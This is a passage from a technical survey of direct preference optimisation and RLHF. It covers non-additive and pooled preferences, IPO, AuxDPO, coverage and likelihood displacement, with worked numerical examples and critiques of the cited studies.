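In the example, going from C to B to A and back to C gives $1+1-0.405=1.595$. The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average of the squared curl over prompts and over triples of responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the data. It is zero exactly when some reward function reproduces the preferences through the Bradley–Terry model.

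They use it to bound the excess loss, which is how far the DPO loss stays above that of a predictor that knows the true probability for every pair. If the network can represent the best-fitting scores, the lowest excess loss satisfies

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I\;\le\;\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I$$

The lower bound requires every true and predicted probability to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

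The upper bound comes from a least-squares fit. If the data contain the three responses equally often, the best-fitting scores divide the miss of 1.595 evenly among the three log-odds, so each is wrong by 0.53. In general, the mean squared error of this fit is $\mathcal I/3$. The second derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4, so an error of $e$ in the log-odds adds at most $e^2/8$ to the loss. The average added loss is therefore at most $\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{\mathcal I}{3}=\tfrac{\mathcal I}{24}$.

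With equal sampling, 6 of the 27 possible triples contain three different responses, so $\mathcal I=\tfrac{6}{27}\times 1.595^2\approx 0.565$. The upper bound is 0.024, and the lower bound is 0.007 with $\delta$ just below 0.269. The actual excess loss is 0.020.

A network that cannot represent the best-fitting scores adds another term to the upper bound. Wills and colleagues prove that making the network larger can shrink this term to zero but leaves the curl term unchanged. If a network gives each response one score, as the implicit reward does, the differences between scores sum to zero around every triangle, however many parameters the network has. The next section covers errors caused by the network itself.

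The analysis excludes pairs on which annotators always agree, because their log-odds are infinite. The excess loss can also be positive when the rankings are correct. In the example, the fitted rewards order all three pairs correctly, and the harm comes from the sizes of the gaps, which determine how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work. Many preference datasets could not be used for this, because they have only two responses per prompt and therefore contain no triangles.

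Circular preferences violate additivity more severely. In the earlier example with D, E and F, where each win has probability 2/3, the log-odds around the triangle add to $3\log 2\approx 2.08$. If the pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies such cycles and splits the excess loss into two parts. One part arises when the model's internal representation fails to distinguish responses that people distinguish. The other comes from fitting a single reward to the preferences that the representation preserves. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second. The paper also extends this result to DPO.

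Dong and colleagues' own example has the same circular probabilities and shows the limits of this trade-off. A representation that does not distinguish D from F has an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all from the first part. One that distinguishes all three responses has the same excess loss, all from the second part. If a richer representation keeps all the information in a poorer one, the best attainable loss cannot rise, because the reward need not depend on the extra detail. In experiments on three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss with a representation of intermediate size. Something other than the trade-off must explain that result, such as limited data or restrictions on the fitted reward.

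### Pooling annotators with different rewards

Additivity can also fail when every individual follows the Bradley–Terry model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a population of several types of people, each type with its own reward function. The pooled probability of a choice is the average of the types' probabilities, and in general no single reward function reproduces these averages.

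One of their examples concerns the length of a summary. The three types are equally common.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for people who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for people who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for people who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first because it beats the short one with probability $(0.731+0.047+0.731)/3\approx 0.503$ and the long one with the same probability. A strong preference has little extra weight in a comparison, since a person with a reward gap of 4 casts one vote, just as a person with a gap of 1 does.

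The pooled log-odds in this example are additive, so the triangle-curl is zero and a Bradley–Terry model fits the labels perfectly. A perfect fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward is the average reward. The reversal is small. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, DPO returns the medium summary with probability 0.336 and each of the others with probability 0.332. The policy that maximises the KL-regularised average reward returns the medium summary with probability 0.264 and each of the others with probability 0.368.

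**What DPO recovers.** With unlimited data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a response beats an opponent drawn at random from the data. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work on reward models. It follows from the gradient of the loss, which vanishes only when the average predicted win rate of every response equals the average observed one:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

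The right-hand side increases with $\hat r(x,y)$, so the implicit reward and the Borda count rank the responses in the same order. In the case where C beats A 60% of the time, C's average win rate against the other two is 0.666 in both the labels and the equally weighted fit.

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with. In another of their examples, there are two equally common types. One gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, raising the share of the third from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first response above the second.

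To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues used a choice model to estimate rewards from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appears as an opponent can alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it can alter the top choice. Because these results depend on the choice model and come from survey answers, they are only a rough guide to what to expect from comparisons of text.

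Anonymous labels don't contain enough information to rank responses by average reward. Suppose 70% of annotators have a reward gap of 1 in favour of one response, and the other 30% have a gap of 4 in favour of its rival. Together they choose the first response 51.7% of the time. A population in which everyone has a gap of 0.07 in favour of the first response would produce the same labels, but the rival has the higher average reward only in the mixed population.

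If one annotator of every type labels each pair, the average can be recovered from the unanimous cases. With independent choices and gaps $\Delta_u$ for the types $u$, the probability that everyone prefers $y_1$, divided by the probability that everyone prefers $y_2$, is

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)$$

These log-odds are additive, and dividing them by the number of types gives the average gap. But unanimity can be rare. In the summary example, the three types agree only 9% of the time when comparing the medium summary with the short one. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard the labels on which the types disagree.

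They tested the unanimous-label loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on data relabelled by three simulated types with different length preferences. The order of the implicit rewards matched the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO. For separate reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. However, they redrew the three labels for each pair until all three agreed, so the training set lost no pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of the method's main drawback, which is that it discards pairs with conflicting labels.

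Average reward is also a debatable target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between a person's rewards for two responses reflects how consistently they choose one over the other. Averaging therefore gives more weight to more consistent choosers, who may not be the people who care most.

### A general objective for preferences

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the objective in terms of preference probabilities instead of rewards. Let $\mu$ be the policy that supplies the opponents, and let $\Psi$ be any non-decreasing function of a probability. Their objective, ΨPO, is

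$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the KL-regularised objective with the reward $g(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[\Psi(p(y\succ y'\mid x))]$. The earlier closed form therefore applies, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(g/\beta)$.

DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, then

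$$g(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so $g$ and $r$ are equivalent rewards and have the same optimal policy. Without the Bradley–Terry model, the match is only approximate. In the 60% case with equal sampling, averaging the log-odds gives gaps of 0.468 between neighbouring responses, while minimising the DPO loss gives 0.465.

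Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. If one response always beats another, its log-odds of winning are infinite, and no finite $\beta$ can offset them.

### Labels that never disagree

All the labels for a pair of responses can agree even when the preference is uncertain. If annotators prefer one response 80% of the time and the dataset has three labels for the pair, all three agree 52% of the time. If the pair has only one label, disagreement is impossible. When the labels agree, the loss on the pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward widens. That gap is $\beta$ times the change in the log-ratio of the two responses, so the log-ratio grows without limit for every positive $\beta$.

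The gap grows more slowly as the gradient weight shrinks. In the running example with $\beta=1$ and the single label "C over A", a thousand updates with a step size of 1 produce a gap of about 7.6. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that $\beta$ can affect how fast training approaches the extreme solution but not where it ends up.

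They also prove that the extreme solution need not favour the winner. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is freely adjustable, the loss reaches its minimum when the probability of every losing response falls to zero and every winner keeps some positive probability, however small. With the single label "C over A", the policy (0, 0.99, 0.01) has the same loss as (0, 0, 1), although it almost always returns B, a response nobody has judged.

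### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues avoid the infinite log-odds by choosing the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$. The reward of a response is then its win rate against $\mu$, written $p(y\succ\mu)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The resulting method is identity preference optimisation (IPO). To derive its loss, fix a prompt and let

$$h_\pi(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

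The closed form implies that the optimal policy satisfies $h_\pi(y,y')=\big(p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)\big)/\beta$ for every pair. Training a policy by minimising the squared error in this equation would require the win rates, but the data contain only individual labels.

Let the label $I$ be 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if $y'$ wins. Azar and colleagues show that replacing the difference in win rates with $I$ changes the expected squared error only by a constant, provided that $y$ and $y'$ are drawn independently from $\mu$. This holds because $h_\pi$ is a term for $y$ minus the same term for $y'$. When the square is expanded and averaged, each term is multiplied only by the average label for its own response, which is the win rate for $y$ and one minus the win rate for $y'$.

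Each comparison supplies two such labels, 1 in the order winner–loser and 0 in the reverse order. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\bigg[\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\bigg]$$

IPO thus pulls the gap in implicit reward, $\beta h_\pi$, towards 1/2 for each labelled pair, whereas a DPO label always pushes the gap wider.

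When one of two responses is always preferred and the reference policy is uniform, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This is 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.622 at $\beta=1$ and 0.512 at $\beta=10$. Under DPO, the probability tends to 1 for all three values of $\beta$.

Azar and colleagues trained policies for a three-action bandit on a dataset with one label per pair of actions, in which the first action beat both others and the second beat the third. They trained for 18,000 updates with each of ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing the first action at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. If the reference policy is uniform, the exact IPO solution gives the actions probabilities of 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230 at $\beta=1$, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at $\beta=0.1$.

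Their second experiment makes the opposite point, that DPO drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero. Such actions are common in small datasets, where many responses appear only once. (The dataset as printed leaves out the third action altogether, in which case neither loss would change that action's score.)

Another experiment has four actions. The fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75, and the first beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the third and fourth. Azar and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.1$ IPO favours the fourth action and DPO the first, and they attribute the DPO result to the 0.99 probability. But if all pairs are equally common, the DPO result can't be the optimum of the DPO loss. The Borda counts are then 0.498 for the first action and 0.688 for the fourth, so the optimum would also rank the fourth highest. Uneven sampling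 or incomplete training might explain the reported result. The argument about labels that never disagree does not depend on this result.

IPO drops the assumption that log-odds are additive, but it still assigns one score to each response. It therefore cannot reach the target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ for all three pairs in the first bandit experiment, since two gaps of that size would add up to a third gap of $1/\beta$. The least-squares solution has a gap of $1/(3\beta)$ between neighbouring actions.

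IPO's reward is the Borda count itself, so it also depends on which opponents appear in the data. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classifies IPO as robust to a wrong preference model but not to a wrong reference policy, and DPO as vulnerable to both.

IPO and DPO also need different values of $\beta$. In the running example with its original Bradley–Terry probabilities and opponents drawn from the reference policy, IPO at $\beta=1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256. DPO at the same $\beta$ returns C about twice as often as IPO does. Win rates span a much narrower range than rewards, so the same penalty keeps IPO closer to the reference policy.

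### Does a separate reward model help?

Two-stage RLHF usually fits its reward model with the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so switching from DPO to RLHF does not remove the assumption. Azar and colleagues prove that if a reward function minimises the reward-model loss, its optimal policy also minimises the DPO loss, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. In the 60% case, both methods learn gaps of 0.465. When preferences from different annotators are pooled, both methods also rank responses by Borda count.

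The proof doesn't cover labels that never disagree, because no finite reward then minimises the loss. A freely adjustable reward model would diverge too, but developers do not train reward models to that limit. Azar and colleagues argue that regularisation, which Christiano and colleagues already used, keeps the learned rewards finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy in the second stage. If a reward model gives C a reward 2 higher than A's, the optimal policy at $\beta=10$ multiplies the odds of C against A by only $e^{0.2}\approx 1.22$.

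Stopping DPO when its implicit reward gap reaches 2 would raise the odds by the same factor, so early stopping offers similar protection on a single pair. The practical advantage of two stages is that a developer can regularise the reward model and check it on held-out comparisons before training the policy, whereas in DPO the same parameters determine both the reward and the policy.

Fisch and colleagues use this separate control in offline training. They first fit a reward model, then train the policy to match the reward model's gap between two responses, using the same squared error that Viano and colleagues apply to rating gaps. The target is finite because the reward model outputs finite numbers. IPO is the special case, up to the scale of $\beta$, in which the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses is the same for every pair.

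To test the method, they built training sets of 30,000 summary comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. On biased sets, the distilled policies did significantly better than DPO and IPO, particularly when training also penalised distance from the reference policy. On unbiased data, the methods performed similarly. This is evidence that a separate reward model can make offline training more robust to biased labels, although the experiment does not isolate the effect of labels that never disagree.

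## Limits of the policy class and of the data

The closed form for the optimal policy assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real network can represent only some distributions, and it trains on comparisons of only some responses. Either limit can prevent DPO from finding the optimal policy even when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as we assume throughout this section.

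### Projection onto the policy class

Every policy that a network can represent has an implicit reward. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of these rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited labels DPO makes the same frequency-weighted fit as in the previous section, but only over the rewards in $\mathcal R$:

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{\hat r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\hat r}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

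Here $n$ is the number of comparisons between the two responses in the data, $p^*$ is the true preference probability, and $p_{\hat r}$ is the probability predicted by the implicit reward. If the true reward is equivalent to a member of $\mathcal R$, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO projects the true reward onto $\mathcal R$, and the counts determine which errors remain. This misspecification comes from the network, whereas in the previous section it came from the annotators.

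Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. These are the rewards of B, C and A in the running example, so the same letters will do here, but the reference policy is now uniform. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(B)=\frac{e^{\theta}}{N},\qquad \pi_\theta(C)=\frac{e^{-\theta}}{N},\qquad \pi_\theta(A)=\frac{1}{N},\qquad N=1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}$$

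The implicit reward of B is $\beta\theta$ higher than that of A, and the implicit reward of C is $\beta\theta$ lower than that of A. The policy can therefore raise B relative to A only by lowering C relative to A. The true rewards of B and C are higher than A's by 1 and 2 respectively, so no value of $\theta$ can match both gaps.

Suppose 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 5% are between each of the other pairs. Most labels then pull $\beta\theta$ towards 1, and the loss is lowest at $\beta\theta \approx 0.60$. With $\beta=1$, the results for different datasets are as follows.

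| Data or policy | Probabilities (A, B, C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons A against B | 0.296, 0.541, 0.162 | 0.87 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.314, 0.205, 0.481 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons B against C | 0.308, 0.188, 0.504 | 1.20 |
| Best policy in the class | 0.245, 0.091, 0.664 | 1.42 |

In the first of these datasets, DPO raises the probability of the second-best response, halves that of the best one and ends up with a lower average reward than the reference policy. If the other two pairs are equally common, this reversal begins once comparisons of A and B make up more than about 65% of the data. Neither more labels in the same proportions nor a better optimiser would help, because this policy exactly minimises the expected loss.

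Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy belongs to the policy class and has zero KL penalty, so the policy that maximises the objective must have an average reward at least as high as the reference policy's.

Gopalan and colleagues state their result for sufficiently large $\beta$. Their analysis replaces the curved set $\mathcal R$ with a flat one that touches it at the reference policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and the approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$. The reversal in the example does not need a large $\beta$, because the gaps in implicit reward there are exactly proportional to $\theta$ and the average reward is below 1 for every positive $\theta$. The condition matters for the remedy they propose.

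### AuxDPO

When $\beta$ is large, the policy that RLHF finds within a restricted class depends on only part of the reward. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at the reference policy, which describes how small changes in the parameters affect each response. Two rewards that differ by $\delta(x,y)$ lead to the same RLHF policy if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big]=0$$

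AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response and minimises the DPO loss jointly over the policy and the offsets, subject to this condition. The offsets fit the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot express, so the policy's parameters don't have to fit it.

In the example, the condition requires B and C to have the same offset and leaves A's offset free. AuxDPO can then fit all three reward gaps exactly. The offsets of B and C cancel, so the gap between them is $2\beta\theta$. Its true value is $-1$, so AuxDPO gives $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and always raises C, regardless of which pairs are common in the data.

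How close AuxDPO comes to the best policy in the class depends on the large-$\beta$ condition. At $\beta=10$, AuxDPO gives $\theta=-0.050$ and the best value is $-0.053$. At $\beta=1$, it gives $\theta=-0.5$ and the best value is about $-1.0$, so its average reward is 1.20 rather than the best policy's 1.42.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They compared it with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that adds a term to stop preferred responses from losing probability. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and another on 80% of the benchmark's questions.

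| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO was also better than DPO at ranking preferred responses above rejected ones in every setting tested, with three models and two benchmarks, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one setting.

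It isn't clear that these large gains come from removing misspecification. The offsets cover only the $2n$ responses in the training set. A large model has far more than $2n$ parameters, so the gradients of those responses are probably linearly independent, and if they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty computed on each batch and add a separate term to keep the offsets from vanishing. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving each training example some slack. A network with more parameters than comparisons may also be able to fit every gap in its training set without offsets.

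### When two-stage RLHF beats DPO, and when it loses

Two-stage RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, and either network may be too limited to represent its target. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two-stage RLHF with DPO under unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measures each final policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

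| Reward model class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the optimal policy | Both methods are optimal |
| Contains the true reward | Too weak | RLHF is at least as good, and can be better |
| Too weak | Contains the optimal policy | DPO is at least as good, and can be better |
| Too weak | Too weak | Equal if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

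One example covers the two middle rows. Two responses have reward 1, a third has reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy class forces the implicit reward of the third response to be the average of the other two. Annotators have no preference between the two good responses, and the comparisons of each with the bad one pull the parameter in opposite directions with equal strength. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy for every $\beta$.

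RLHF can do better by favouring one good response over the other two. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy in the class almost always returns that response, which raises the objective from 0.67 to 0.89. The advantage disappears when $\beta$ is above 1/3, because the penalty makes the uniform policy the best in the class.

If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, the reward model learns a constant, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO with an unrestricted policy, however, finds the optimum.

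Some cases in the last row show only that a result is possible. In one, a richer reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but their objective values differ by only about 0.000005.

Shi and colleagues checked the middle rows with GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, and took the true rewards from another model of that size. RLHF did better than DPO when it had the true rewards and half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model could adjust only its last block and output layer.

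Direct preference optimisation and explicit reward modelling can need different amounts of data, even when the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy for it. A reward model scores finished responses, while a policy has to give each token a probability that depends on how good the possible continuations are under the reference policy. These probabilities can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

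Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity estimates reward gaps with a squared error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$.

The second rate falls faster as $n$ grows, so the bounds separate the methods only while $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=10$, this threshold is about a million comparisons, ignoring constants. The reward model also needs a penalty that favours sparse solutions, which the usual Bradley–Terry loss does not include.

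Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds for linear rewards with $d$ features. They measured policies by reward alone, without the KL penalty. In Shi and colleagues' summary, when the reward class contains the true reward, the statistical error from $n$ comparisons is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. Ignoring constants, DPO has the smaller bound once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, which at $\beta=0.1$ means more than 100 comparisons per feature. If the class does not contain the true reward, RLHF has an additional error because even the best reward in the class is only an approximation. DPO instead has an additional bias that depends on how far the best regularised policy in its class is from the ideal one.

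In these results, the better of the two methods depends on which network is more restrictive, how simple the reward is and how much data there is.

### Coverage

The projection formula has no terms for pairs that never appear in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show how much this can matter. They assume that the data come from the reference policy and define *global coverage* as the existence of a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

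$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\qquad\text{for all }x,y$$

The reference policy therefore gives every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. For a language model, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite if responses have a maximum length, but it is astronomically large.

Their counterexample has three responses, two of which the reference policy covers. Suppose the reference policy returns A and B half the time each and never returns C, with rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy returns A with probability 0.269 and B with probability 0.731. Lowering the implicit rewards of both by 0.1 reduces their probabilities to 0.243 and 0.662, and the remaining 0.095 has to go to C.

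The implicit reward is wrong by only 0.1 on every response in the data. The gap between A and B is still 1, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the policy can now return C, which the reference policy never returns, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. If C has a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ instead of zero, the divergence is about 4.2, compared with 0.11 for the optimal policy.

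Gopalan and colleagues object that DPO might never produce such a policy, and the objection has some merit. If each response has its own adjustable score, training on A and B does not change C's score, so C remains very unlikely. The counterexample proves that a low loss does not guarantee a good policy. Whether training produces a bad one depends on how the network generalises from A and B to C.

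**What coverage guarantees.** Song and colleagues bound the shortfall of a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for an estimated reward $\hat r$. For a single prompt, with true reward $r^*$ and optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)-\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the KL-regularised objective. The errors that matter are those on responses from the optimal policy and from the learned policy, but the data reveal errors only on responses from the reference policy. Under global coverage, no response is more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as common under either policy as in the data. If the mean squared error on the data is $\varepsilon$, the shortfall is therefore at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$.

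Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails on their three-response example even though it has global coverage with a constant of 3. This is compatible with the result of Song and colleagues, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the data. A policy class that is too weak can make that assumption impossible to satisfy.

**What two-stage RLHF needs.** Suppose every score that a reward model can output lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the policy that maximises the learned objective must do at least as well:

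$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

RLHF therefore needs coverage only for policies within this distance of the reference policy. In the example where C has probability $10^{-20}$, with $R'=2$ and $\beta=1$, the closed form can multiply that probability by at most $e^{4}\approx 55$, however wrong the score for C is. DPO has no such limit, because the implicit reward of an unseen response can be arbitrarily large.

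The protection weakens quickly as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor could be as large as $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, which would allow C a probability of 0.002. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still permit exponentially large ratios. Their guarantee is useful only if the constant for nearby policies is reasonably small.

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) is a compromise that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on new responses from the current policy. These responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither annotators nor a reward model during training. On summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%.

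### Why preferred responses can lose probability

During DPO training, the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses often fall together. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Dividing the probabilities of both responses by 10 leaves the loss unchanged.

Part of the fall is unavoidable. The average implicit reward under the reference policy is

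$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which is negative for every policy other than the reference. (The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in the KL-regularised objective.) In the original running example at $\beta=1$, the average is $-0.327$. Responses drawn from the reference policy must therefore lose log-probability on average, whatever the labels are.

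This alone does not determine what happens to the preferred responses. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can rise as long as that of the rejected ones falls more. But developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble the policy's own samples, so their average log-probability must fall too. *From r to Q* explains the fall this way. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the reference policy generates both responses, and offer another explanation.

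**Generalisation to better responses.** Suppose the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, the data compare only A and B, and the network's features place B halfway between A and C. Labels that put B one point above A then imply that C is two points above A. At $\beta=1$, DPO gives the three responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The preferred response B has lost probability to C, a better response that no annotator has seen. Song and colleagues give a similar example, but the rewards printed in it make the unseen response the worst of the three.

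The same features would raise C just as much if C were a terrible response. In an experiment with 500 unrelated responses, half of them missing from the data, Song and colleagues found that DPO raised the average probability of the missing half. This result must depend on how they parameterised or optimised the policy. If the policy has one softmax score per response, starts uniform and is trained by plain gradient descent, each label raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, so the missing responses cannot gain probability as a group. They can gain if the policy does not start uniform, as B did earlier after a single label preferring C to A.

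**Likelihood displacement.** If each response has its own score, a gradient step on a single pair always raises the preferred response's probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show that this fails in real networks even in the simplest case. They call it *likelihood displacement* when the log-probability of preferred responses falls while the loss improves, and catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse responses.

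In one experiment, models trained on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with two possible responses of one token each. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because mostly variants such as "yes" replaced it.

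The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, and the score of each token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. To widen the gap between the preferred and dispreferred tokens, a gradient step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{w}-W_{l}$. This changes the score of every other token by an amount proportional to

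$$\big\langle W_z,\;W_w-W_l\big\rangle$$

Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures negation, with values of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The direction from "Never" to "No" then points away from negation. Moving $h$ two units along it changes the scores of the three tokens by −2, −4 and +2. Initial probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

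For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same for the other response. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and sets several coefficients to one, so it needed an empirical check. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained it in groups with low scores. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict the losses.

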